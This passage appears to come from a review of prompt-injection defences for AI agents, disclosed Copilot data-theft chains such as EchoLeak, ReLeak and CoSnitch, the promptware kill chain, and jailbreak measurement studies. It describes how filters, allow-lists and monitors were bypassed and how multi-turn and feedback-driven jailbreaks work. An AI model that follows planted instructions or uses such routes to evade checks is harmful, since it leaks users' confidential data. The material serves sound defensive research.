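Hiding data in variables recovers some of the task completions lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of checks, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Many of the banking failures were by design. When a user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a file, reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the monitor blocks the payment.

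The result of zero successful attacks needs some qualification, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of AgentDojo's attacks uses. A company labeling its own data can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, which is still a stronger guarantee than a filter provides.

### Progent and its rules

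*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example that the assistant may send chat messages only to the user's own account. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Developers can add it to an existing agent through a proxy, whereas CaMeL requires them to rebuild the agent.

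Because every task needs different permissions, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request. Suppose the user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list turns out to include summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's chat account, so the language model proposes new rules that allow these steps.

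An attacker could plant text to get permissions added in the same way. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly, to compare the old and new rules. If *P* is the old policy, *P*′ the new one, and *A*(*P*) the set of calls that *P* allows, the solver checks whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If a rule change only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve it. Permissions can't grow without approval, even if planted text has misled the model that proposes the rules. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

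Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o acting as the agent and writing the rules. In that test, Progent automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee against unapproved expansion had no effect, and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The rate was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed unchanged throughout. It was zero when a person reviewed each set of rules and each expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never grant unrestricted access to the payment tool.

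### An attack designed for Progent

Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the model that updates the rules, and the success rate rose only slightly. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. Progent reduced the mean success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. They also wrote an adaptive attack by hand, which presented the harmful action as a routine part of the task so that the model would add a rule allowing it. It succeeded 2.6% of the time.

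Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and did not test optimised attacks or attacks that use only permitted tools. Nasr and colleagues put far more effort into their attacks when they broke most of twelve other defences.

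In this setting, the defence also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues had found little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so a small model may be poor at writing rules.

### Comparing monitors on real models

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several monitors in November on 13 tasks, some set in an industrial plant. The tests used two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attack episodes for each combination of defence and model. The table shows how often the system carried out the attacker's goal.

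| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a detector | 10% | 0% |
| Monitor with a list of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Monitor that also checks arguments strictly | 9% | 22% |
| Monitor with permissions tied to the task | 1% | 8% |
| Task-bound monitor, marking and detector | 0% | 0% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor blocked nearly all of these proposals. Every attack that got past it came in one task, where the assistant had permission to write a status report and the planted text made it write a false one.

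The larger model's detector did better than the task-bound monitor alone, which suggests that detection can help. But all of these attacks were fixed in advance, and detectors tend to fail when attackers adapt. The monitor also had an advantage, because its permissions were identical to the list the researchers used to judge whether an action was authorised. This partly explains its low rates on the other tasks.

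The task-bound monitor didn't make the models less useful. The larger model completed 99% of harmless tasks with or without it. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the monitor blocked unauthorised actions that the model attempted without any planted instructions.

In a separate test without a model, Aljumaily and colleagues gave each monitor 33 working variants of the attacks. The list of allowed tools let through 27, a simple argument check 18, a stricter one 6, and the task-bound monitor 1. A reference monitor's guarantee therefore depends on implementation details, such as whether it recognises an address written in an unusual form.

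### Wrong labels and missing rules

CaMeL and FIDES trust whatever the user types, so both wrongly label pasted text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so untrusted data gets through if its label is forgotten. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, a value also loses its labels once it enters the model's conversation, for example in a summary. That paper proposes checking the agent's code before it runs, so that a function handling secret data cannot print, write files or use the network.

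Rules have the same weakness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on the rules being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write them. Simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues suggest that missing rules increase the damage. They scored the worst damage in each episode from 0 to 10 and assumed a model that always obeys the attacker. The task-bound monitor kept the average to 0.69 with a complete policy, but the average rose to 1.62 when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being absent. The researchers devised the scale themselves, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

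A monitor that checks each call only as it happens can miss a harmful sequence, even with a complete set of rules. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the plan reached the disconnection. CaMeLoT, their extension, checks every possible path through the plan before running any of it. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planning model, which can add the missing step. The method simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

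### Leaks and lies in permitted actions

Suppose a user says, "If I'm free on Thursday, write to the plumber and accept." The message contains nothing from the calendar, so it passes a check on its contents. But the plumber learns that the user is free on Thursday if the message arrives, and he also learns something if it doesn't. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, and an attacker who can influence the conditions in a plan may be able to use one to extract a secret bit by bit.

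CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this kind in their own system. *PolicySniff* (2026) summarises their countermeasures. The system can ask the user to confirm a flow that violates the policy. It also has a strict mode, in which a value carries the labels of the conditions that led to it as well as those of the data it contains. CaMeL programs cannot read a clock, which removes one way of signalling through timing. FIDES's designers chose not to cover implicit flows. They considered full protection too restrictive because it would forbid almost any action an outsider could see after the agent had read something secret.

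False content is harder to deal with. The wrong meeting time in Ines's email and the false status report in the November tests both reached their destination through actions that the user wanted. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as one that steers an agent towards a particular product among several valid choices. It also does not cover attacks on the text of an answer. CaMeL does not cover misleading text either. A monitor can establish that a figure came from the order record and not from the buyer's email, but its labels won't reveal whether the record itself is wrong.

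### Asking a person

When the rules can't settle a case, most of these designs leave the decision to the user. That works only if the user reads each request, and someone who has approved forty harmless ones may not read the next.

An attacker who keeps trying can get past even a reviewer who never tires. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten harmful requests, and each judgement is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% after ten requests and 88% after twenty.

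Aljumaily and colleagues explored this only in simulations. They assumed a reviewer who starts out catching 90% of harmful requests but becomes less careful with repetition, and a model that keeps asking on the attacker's behalf. Without a monitor, the attacker obtained a severe action in every simulated episode. Even when the reviewer did not tire, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of episodes. When the system automatically refused every request after the first in an episode, the success rate fell to 17.3%.

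With the task-bound monitor in place, the simulated attacker never obtained a severe action, with or without a reviewer. The reviewer reduced milder harm from an average of 0.69 to 0.26, but only when the system required approval for any change made after the agent had read untrusted text. This policy required 0.57 approvals per ordinary task. Requiring approval only for the most dangerous tools had no added benefit, since the monitor had already blocked their misuse. How real people would behave is unknown, and the simulated results depend heavily on how the reviewer is assumed to behave.

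### Protected agents that fail together

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, studied systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to other agents. They gave each agent its own copy of CaMeL and found that the combined system could still fail. One agent retrieves untrusted text, and its copy of CaMeL correctly treats the text as data. The coordinator then puts the text into a request to a second agent, which treats the coordinator as its user and therefore gives the text a user's authority.

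This is an input chain through several components. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, any such system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted text has at least one request for which that text can change the plan.

Their remedy gives agents separate channels for sending each other instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction channel. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels.

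Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. The attacks were a fixed set, so newer models may still need protection, but on these figures alone the drop in completed tasks is harder to justify for them. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, individual copies of CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The second channel reduced it by another 3.2 and 0.85 points respectively.

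### Losing less usefulness

AgentDojo's tasks are fairly predictable, which suits a defence that plans ahead. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced tasks that change as the agent works and sometimes require it to follow helpful instructions it finds along the way. Nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on earlier benchmarks struggled on these tasks.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) respond in *ROPE* by dropping the fixed plan. Their system lets the agent choose its steps freely and checks only where an action's sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. Before work begins, a language model reads the user's request and sets a rule for each of these values. A rule might accept only values from the request, or it might also accept values from the user's own protected records or from a sender whom the user named and the mail system authenticated. A fixed program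 then enforces the rules. If the user says "follow Alice's email", the program accepts an address from Alice's authenticated message but rejects the same address from a message that only claims to be from her.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, an undefended agent completed 46.7% of tasks when not under attack, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, it completed 6.7% of tasks. ROPE therefore kept nearly four-fifths of the undefended agent's task completion rate, although even the undefended agent failed more than half the tasks.

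*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) doesn't need a separate set of rules for each task. Mail and payment tools already return identities in dedicated fields, such as "sender" or "account", while planted instructions usually arrive in free text. SPILLWAY allows an action if the user named its target or a tool returned the target in one of those fields. The assistant can reply to Ines because her address is in the sender field, but an address that appears only in the body of her email normally fails the check. SPILLWAY lets a language model reconsider some refusals, but never those whose target was in text that SPILLWAY had already removed as a suspected injection.

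In Lim and colleagues' tests, no standard AgentDojo attack redirected an action to the attacker's target. SPILLWAY also completed more tasks than ROPE in all seven environments used to compare them. These results come from the system's own designers, who wrote one of its removal rules for the template that AgentDojo's standard attack uses. The guarantee covers only where an action goes, so sending Ines a false meeting time at her correct address does not violate it.

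## Chained weaknesses found in deployed assistants

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. An outsider could have stolen a company's confidential data by emailing one of its employees, who did not have to open the message or click on anything. Researchers at Aim Security had found the weakness that January and named it EchoLeak. The attack had to get past Microsoft's filter on incoming text, its filter on Copilot's answers, and its list of the sites Copilot's chat window could contact.

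### Three controls in Copilot

Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail and files and adding what it finds to the model's input. An email from a stranger can therefore end up in the same input as an internal budget. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) worked out which controls failed from public reports, without repeating the attack.

| Control | What it should have ensured | Assumption that failed |
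|---|---|---|
| Classifier for planted instructions | Copilot never acts on a stranger's orders | An attack looks different from ordinary business mail |
| Filter on answers | Answers contain no working links to outside sites | The filter recognises every form of link |
| List of approved sites | The chat window never contacts a stranger's server | An approved service never passes requests on to other sites |

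If the classifier alone had failed, Copilot would have given an odd answer that only the employee could see. If the answer filter had also failed, data could have left the company, but only if the employee clicked a link. The list of approved sites should have stopped the chat window from making the connection without a click, but it failed because one of Microsoft's own services was on the list and would fetch pages from elsewhere.

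The classifier and the answer filter each let through something they were meant to stop, while the list worked as written. EchoLeak is therefore a less pure input chain than the multi-agent failure that Peters-Gill and colleagues described, in which every copy of CaMeL worked correctly.

Three layers also protect less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates. If each stops 90% of attacks and they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. But an attacker can work on one layer at a time, and a gap in a fixed rule stays open until someone repairs it. Aim's researchers found a gap in each layer, and after that the one-in-a-thousand estimate no longer applied.

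Microsoft fixed the weakness on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, the company describes the problem as fully mitigated, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists it as not exploited. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), neither the user nor an administrator would have seen any sign of the theft, so the claim that no one exploited the weakness depends largely on what Microsoft could find in its own records. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked against a product in use, but they know of no victims.

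### Which repair would have been enough?

Reddy and Gujral list eight possible repairs and mark which part of the attack each would stop. They mention "our tests" in one sentence but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the marks are their judgement.

The paper's text and table contradict each other on the most interesting repair, which is to never let Copilot use mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. According to the text, EchoLeak "fails by design" with this repair in place, but the table lists the repair as failing to prevent the theft. The text is more convincing. If the stranger's email and the confidential file never enter the model's input together, the email can't influence what the model does with the file, regardless of the other controls.

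That repair would interfere with some legitimate requests. For example, an employee might ask whether a supplier's new delivery date breaches the contract. The date is in an outsider's email and the contract is an internal file, so Copilot needs both. Reddy and Gujral suggest using internal sources by default and adding outside ones only when the user asks. This would allow the contract question, but an attack hidden in the email could still reach Copilot.

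The other place to break the chain is where data leaves the assistant. The developer can stop the chat window from automatically contacting external servers, or can send every such request through a service that checks the full destination. Reddy and Gujral also recommend a strict list of approved sites, but EchoLeak got past such a list. A better list has to account for what each approved service will do on someone else's behalf.

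In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison describes the attack as an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products. These thefts require what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. A mail assistant can hardly do its job without the first two, so the third is usually the easiest to remove. Microsoft reportedly addressed both exposure and exfiltration, with options to keep outside messages out of some answers and a filter that strips links and images from incoming text.

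### New features, new exits

Closing exits works only if the developer knows about all of them, and in December 2026 the same research team published three more. The team by then belonged to Cato Networks, a company that sells security products for AI and had bought Aim in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), Cato's announcement of the findings, describes three "zero-click" chains, meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything unusual. An email sits unread until the user asks Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieves it.

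Faisal (2026) describes the three routes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Each could have led to the loss of confidential work data.

| Copilot feature | Assumption that failed | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The sealed environment has no connection to the outside | September 17 |
| Creating documents | A saved document can't cause data to leave the company | November 11 |
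| Showing images | A Microsoft service that fetches images won't carry data to strangers | November 15 |

The assumption about images is almost the same as the one that failed in EchoLeak. The other two assumptions concern actions Copilot takes besides displaying an answer, so even a perfect filter on the chat window would not have helped with them. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions blocked none of the three chains.

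Cato reported the problems between July 29 and August 20, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the code feature and twelve to sixteen weeks to fix the images. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial reason to say so, although Microsoft considered all three problems serious enough to patch.

ReLeak was a research demonstration, and Microsoft had patched every part of it before the public heard of it. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that Cato built the attacks to look for vulnerabilities and design defences. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knows of no use outside its own research. Some readers will have believed that criminals were using ReLeak, because the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026)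 continues "new ReLeak campaign looks to steal data from victims", and in security reporting a campaign normally means a series of attacks on real targets.

The word "hackers" can cause the same confusion. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (January 2026) opened by saying that a weakness had "allowed hackers" to take users' data, and only then explained that the hackers were researchers from the security company Varonis.

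### When the assistant remembers

In EchoLeak and ReLeak, the planted email works only when Copilot retrieves it, which depends on what the user asks. Planted text is much more likely to reach the model if it is stored in an assistant's permanent memory, because the application adds that memory to later conversations whatever their subject.

In August 2026, Varonis showed that three weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot could be chained together, and named the chain CoSnitch. Microsoft catalogued the three together as CVE-2026-24301. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, one of them let a web page put instructions into Copilot's permanent memory for a user when Copilot summarised the page. Microsoft was relying on that memory to contain only what the user wanted there. The possible harm extended to mail, files and calendars if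 the user had connected them to Copilot.

Varonis warned that the usual responses to a stolen account, changing the password and logging out every device, would not remove the planted instructions, since the attacker was not using the account. Someone had to find and delete the false memory.

This case fits the definition of an input chain better than EchoLeak does. Summarising a web page is harmless, and so is the question the user asks a week later. A filter that judges each conversation separately may find nothing wrong with the second one, because the attacker's words now come from the user's saved memories. The saved text loses the label showing its source unless the developer stores that label with it.

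Copilot also explained why it was refusing the researchers' requests, which revealed information about its defences. McKenzie and colleagues had warned in 2025 that informative refusals help attackers. Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025 and fixed it on its servers about eight months later, without publishing how. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused it.

### What recurs at other companies

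Copilot appears in so many of these cases partly because it is widely used and can access valuable data, which makes it attractive for security companies to study. The assumptions that failed are not unique to Microsoft.

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four teams disclosed weaknesses in AI agents within about ten days in July 2026, and argues that the weaknesses share one underlying flaw. In one case, Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which waited for the user to click before starting certain built-in tasks but did not check that a person had made the click. Another browser extension could therefore start a task that read the user's mail, documents or calendar. Manifold rated the problem's severity as high, and as critical for users who had told the assistant to act without asking first. Another of the July attacks used poisoned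 memory.

In the Claude for Chrome case, the ordinary program around the model wrongly treated a signal from another program as the user's consent. The task was legitimate and the model performed it as designed, so no email or web page had to mislead the model. Better training against planted instructions would not have changed the result.

Lists of trusted addresses are another recurring weakness. In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot, this one requiring a click. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) notes that the link led to a Microsoft site, so tools that screen links might not flag it. In 2025 researchers found that Salesforce's agent still trusted a web address whose registration had lapsed and that anyone could buy for five dollars. In both cases the control checked only the address,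 which had once been a good sign of who was behind it.

Chained weaknesses are also hard to rate. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* notes that the three weaknesses in SearchLeak could do little harm separately, and reports that Microsoft rated the whole chain 10 out of 10. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. According to Expert Insights, these two scores differ because Microsoft counted the victim's click as a mitigating factor, while the database assumed that no click was necessary. A company that rates weaknesses separately and repairs the most severe first could leave all three parts of such a chain near the bottom of its list.

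### The promptware kill chain

A "kill chain" lists the stages of an attack so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It argues that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which it calls promptware, and divides promptware attacks into seven stages. It also classifies 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column shows how many of the 36 included each stage.

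| Stage | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past a restriction | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out which data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays in stored documents or memory | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
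| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, agents or programs | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

A defence that works only by keeping hostile text out gives no protection once some gets in. *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection* (Heaton, 2026) therefore recommends expecting hostile text to get in and defending every later stage as well, which it summarises as breaking the chain at stages two to seven. Heaton's consultancy sells reviews of companies' AI systems, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

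The counts suggest that some later stages are better places to interrupt an attack than others. Nineteen of the 36 incidents did not involve persistence, so protecting memory would not have helped against them. Few incidents involved reconnaissance or command and control. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers can skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. Only the first and last stages occur in every incident, so if defenders have to give up on stopping the first, they must rely mainly on restricting what the application can do. Protecting memory and preventing spread are still worthwhile, because they limit how long an attack lasts and how many people it reaches.

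Brodt and colleagues also see attacks becoming more elaborate. None of the three incidents from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. No attack had more than five. The first increase is striking, but the second, from 58% to 71%, could easily be chance with so few cases. The researchers also chose prominent incidents, and an attack with five stages attracts more attention than one with two.

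### Where the comparison with malware misleads

Comparing injections to malware makes it clear that they can do more than make a chatbot say something embarrassing, but it also implies things that are not true of most of these attacks.

A planted instruction works only if the model follows it, and Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome is non-deterministic. An attack that succeeds in a demonstration may fail the next day on the same assistant, whereas malware normally does the same thing every time on a given computer.

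"Privilege escalation" is the most misleading of the borrowed terms. On an ordinary computer it means gaining new permissions, such as an administrator's. Brodt and colleagues use it for getting a model to do something it can do but would normally refuse, and they equate it with jailbreaking. For EchoLeak, they list under this heading that Copilot automatically mixed outside mail with internal data. This required no jailbreak, because Copilot is designed to look things up in the user's files. An administrator who takes the term literally will look for a moment when the attacker gained new rights, but there wasn't one, because the user had granted Copilot those rights long before the email arrived.

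The stages can also overlap or follow each other too quickly for defenders to step in between, although the word suggests separate events. In EchoLeak, one email accomplished several stages, most of them while Copilot composed a single answer. The defences therefore have to be in place beforehand and act automatically.

Defenders can often recognise malware by its malicious code. A false statement, such as the buyer's refund figure in the benchmark by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, contains no instruction, so it is hard to describe as a program that runs on the model.

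### Demonstrations and crimes

| Case | Who carried it out | Known criminal use |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Aim Security | None |
| Copilot attack of January 2026 | Varonis | None reported |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Varonis | None |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Cato Networks | None |

Most of the 36 incidents that Brodt and colleagues analyse are likewise demonstrations or academic studies. The first they identify as having a real financial effect happened in November 2024, when somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa was a public game in which people paid to message the agent and the money was the prize for persuading it to make a transfer, so even this was not a theft in the usual sense.

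*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way. The report appeared in a trade publication that also carries sponsored content from security vendors. Developing a tool goes further than talking about one, but neither the report nor the disclosures from Aim, Varonis and Cato establish how many attacks have succeeded or what they have cost. Counts of planted instructions on the web would not show either, because they would measure attempts, some of them jokes or researchers' tests. The companies best placed to do the counting also tend to sell protection against these attacks.

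No victims are known, but some thefts may have gone undetected, because a successful one would leave the victim with little to notice. There are also reasons to think such thefts are rare. An attack like EchoLeak requires a detailed study of one product, and the company can end it for every customer at once by changing its servers. A criminal who wants a firm's data can instead send an employee a fake login page, which takes far less work. Attacks like EchoLeak could become more attractive as assistants gain access to more data and AI makes weaknesses easier to find. The months between discovery and repair would then matter more than they appear to have so far.

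### Limiting the damage

The EchoLeak repairs follow advice from David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to limit what a model could do if a prompt injection succeeds. Keeping strangers' email away from confidential files limits what Copilot can reveal after such an attack, and removing automatic connections limits where it can send the information.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend that organisations have their own assistants ask for consent before contacting anything outside the company, show users when an answer draws on an external source, and record the model's inputs and outputs. The records would make it easier for customers to find out whether anyone had exploited a weakness, which they now mostly have to leave to the supplier.

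Brodt and colleagues recommend that the application ask the user before it stores anything permanently in memory. They accept that users will sometimes approve what they shouldn't. A confirmation that names the source, such as "this came from a web page you summarised", would at least give the user a reason to hesitate.

Brodt and colleagues rate a sealed environment for running actions as one of the few measures that prevent harm by construction, though it makes the assistant much less useful. ReLeak is a reason for caution about that rating. Microsoft had stated in its documentation that Copilot's code environment blocked outgoing connections, but the block failed in Cato's demonstration. Suppliers also keep adding features to these products. Reddy and Gujral advise developers to treat each new feature as a new place to attack, to test it before and after release, and to turn every weakness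 they find into a test that all later versions must pass.

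## What the measurements show about when chains succeed

EchoLeak and ReLeak prove that certain attacks can work, but not how often they succeed. Researchers measure that by running many attempts and counting the successes. Their counts often mix four things that might help an attacker: rewriting a request more than once, spreading it over more turns, using the model's reactions as feedback, and simply trying more often. Only the extra turns can produce an input chain as defined earlier, so a high success rate is not necessarily evidence about chains.

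### Two rewritings against one

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether combining two weak disguises makes a strong one. The study applied all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple rewriting methods to 520 harmful requests. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model, all old by 2026. Each model received only the final text, so the study tested single disguised inputs rather than chains.

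Used alone, the 12 rewritings got a harmful answer 14.8% of the time on average from GPT-3.5, 11.9% from DeepSeek and 7.0% from GPT-4. A single rewriting produced between two-fifths and just over half of those successes. A pair counted as an improvement only if both rewritings were still recognisable in the final text and the pair did better than either one alone. Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met this test, but none met it on all three models.

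Pairs failed for several reasons. The second rewriting often undid the first, much as a translator corrects a typing error, and Bugnot and colleagues set aside the half of the pairs in which this happened most. Pairs could also fail when both rewritings stayed intact. In one group, both survived in about 338 of the 520 requests on average, but the success rate was only 0.76%. Other pairs looked like improvements because they combined a weak rewriting with the strongest one. They easily beat the weak one but did worse than the strong one alone.

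Some of the successful pairs probably passed by luck. A pair passed if it beat the better of its two rewritings by any margin, so a pair that was exactly as good would pass about half the time. The comparison also used all 520 requests for single rewritings but, for pairs, only the requests in which both rewritings survived. If those requests happened to be easier, the pair would look better than it was.

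These results are for chains of two steps in a fixed order, chosen without looking at the model's answers. Adding the second step usually made the attack less effective, though Bugnot and colleagues accept that longer or better-chosen combinations might work better.

### More turns

The best-known evidence for gradual escalation comes from Crescendo, a method Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in 2024, in which a conversation starts on harmless topics and moves step by step towards forbidden ones. Bugnot and colleagues cite a success rate of up to 98% for it against models such as GPT-4. That figure is the best result, and the models are several generations old. Measuring how much the gradual approach contributed would also require knowing how often the same requests succeed in the first message.

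*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026), a small study, had an attacking model hold conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker pursued five harmful goals with each model, for a total of 15 conversations. Three judge models scored every answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (a complete and usable answer). An attack counted as a success if at least two judges gave an answer a score of 4 or higher.

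The attack succeeded in four conversations. Three of these successes came in the first round, from a single input, so they were not chains. In the fourth conversation, GPT-5.2 refused at first and complied in the second round, after the attacker presented the request differently. Even this may have been a reworded second try rather than a combination of two inputs, because the first message produced only a refusal.

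The other 11 conversations ran for the full ten rounds. The attacker declined to write a message three times, which leaves 107 messages that failed. The scores varied in the early rounds and then settled near refusal between rounds six and ten, whereas they should have risen gradually if persistence wore the models down.

That is some evidence against erosion, but the study is too small for it to be strong evidence. With four successes in 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 55%, and each combination of goal and model had only one conversation. Conversations also ended at their first success, so later rounds included only cases where every earlier attempt had failed. We would therefore expect the success rate to fall even if the extra turns helped somewhat.

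The attacker was also poor at long conversations. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages, and in trial runs of more than about 15 turns its messages drifted from its goal to thanking the other model for its insights, so he shortened the conversations to ten rounds. A person who can stay on the goal through a long conversation might do better.

Crescendo's 98% and ADVERSA's four successes don't show how often a conversation succeeds because of the combined effect of its messages. A more informative test would send the final message from each successful conversation alone in a new one. If the message still worked, the earlier turns weren't needed.

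### Feedback, or just more tries?

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The paper's June version covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The experiment started from 7,826 harmful requests, and an open model with its refusals removed served as the attacker. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

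| Kind of attack | Uses the model's answers? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over many rewordings | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated refinement of one message | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The refinement attack covered only part of the list, so its figures are less certain than the others. The fixed disguises, including the kind of encodings that worked well on older models, had almost no effect in nearly 47,000 attempts on each model.

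Attacks that used feedback produced 76% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 (1,000 of 1,315) and 92% of those against Fable 5 (570 of 620). Franco gives higher shares, 94% and 97%, but those include the persuasive rewordings, which use no feedback.

The attacks with feedback also had many more tries, so these results don't show that feedback is what makes an attack work. The refinement attack could run for 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams, which allows up to 96 messages for one request, while the persuasive rewording had one. If each of 96 messages independently had the 0.42% chance of success that a single persuasive message had against Fable 5, about a third of all requests would succeed, far more than the 4.70% that Franco measured. The tries were certainly not independent, but extra tries alone could explain the whole difference between the two attacks. Separating the effect of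 feedback from that of extra tries would require a test in which the attacker gets the same number of messages but can't see the model's answers.

The timing of successes also suggests that feedback played a modest role. In the search against Fable 5, 247 of 477 recorded successes came at the first step, before the attacker had much feedback to learn from. For Fable 5.1, it was 364 of 670. Few further successes came after the third step. The recorded totals do not match the confirmed totals, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

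The results for Fable 5.1 suggest that a new version isn't always safer than the last. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message worked almost as often as the full search, and 18 times as often as it had on Fable 5. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by then, which may explain some of the increase. But Anthropic's own tests also found that Mythos 5.1, a model from the same release, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

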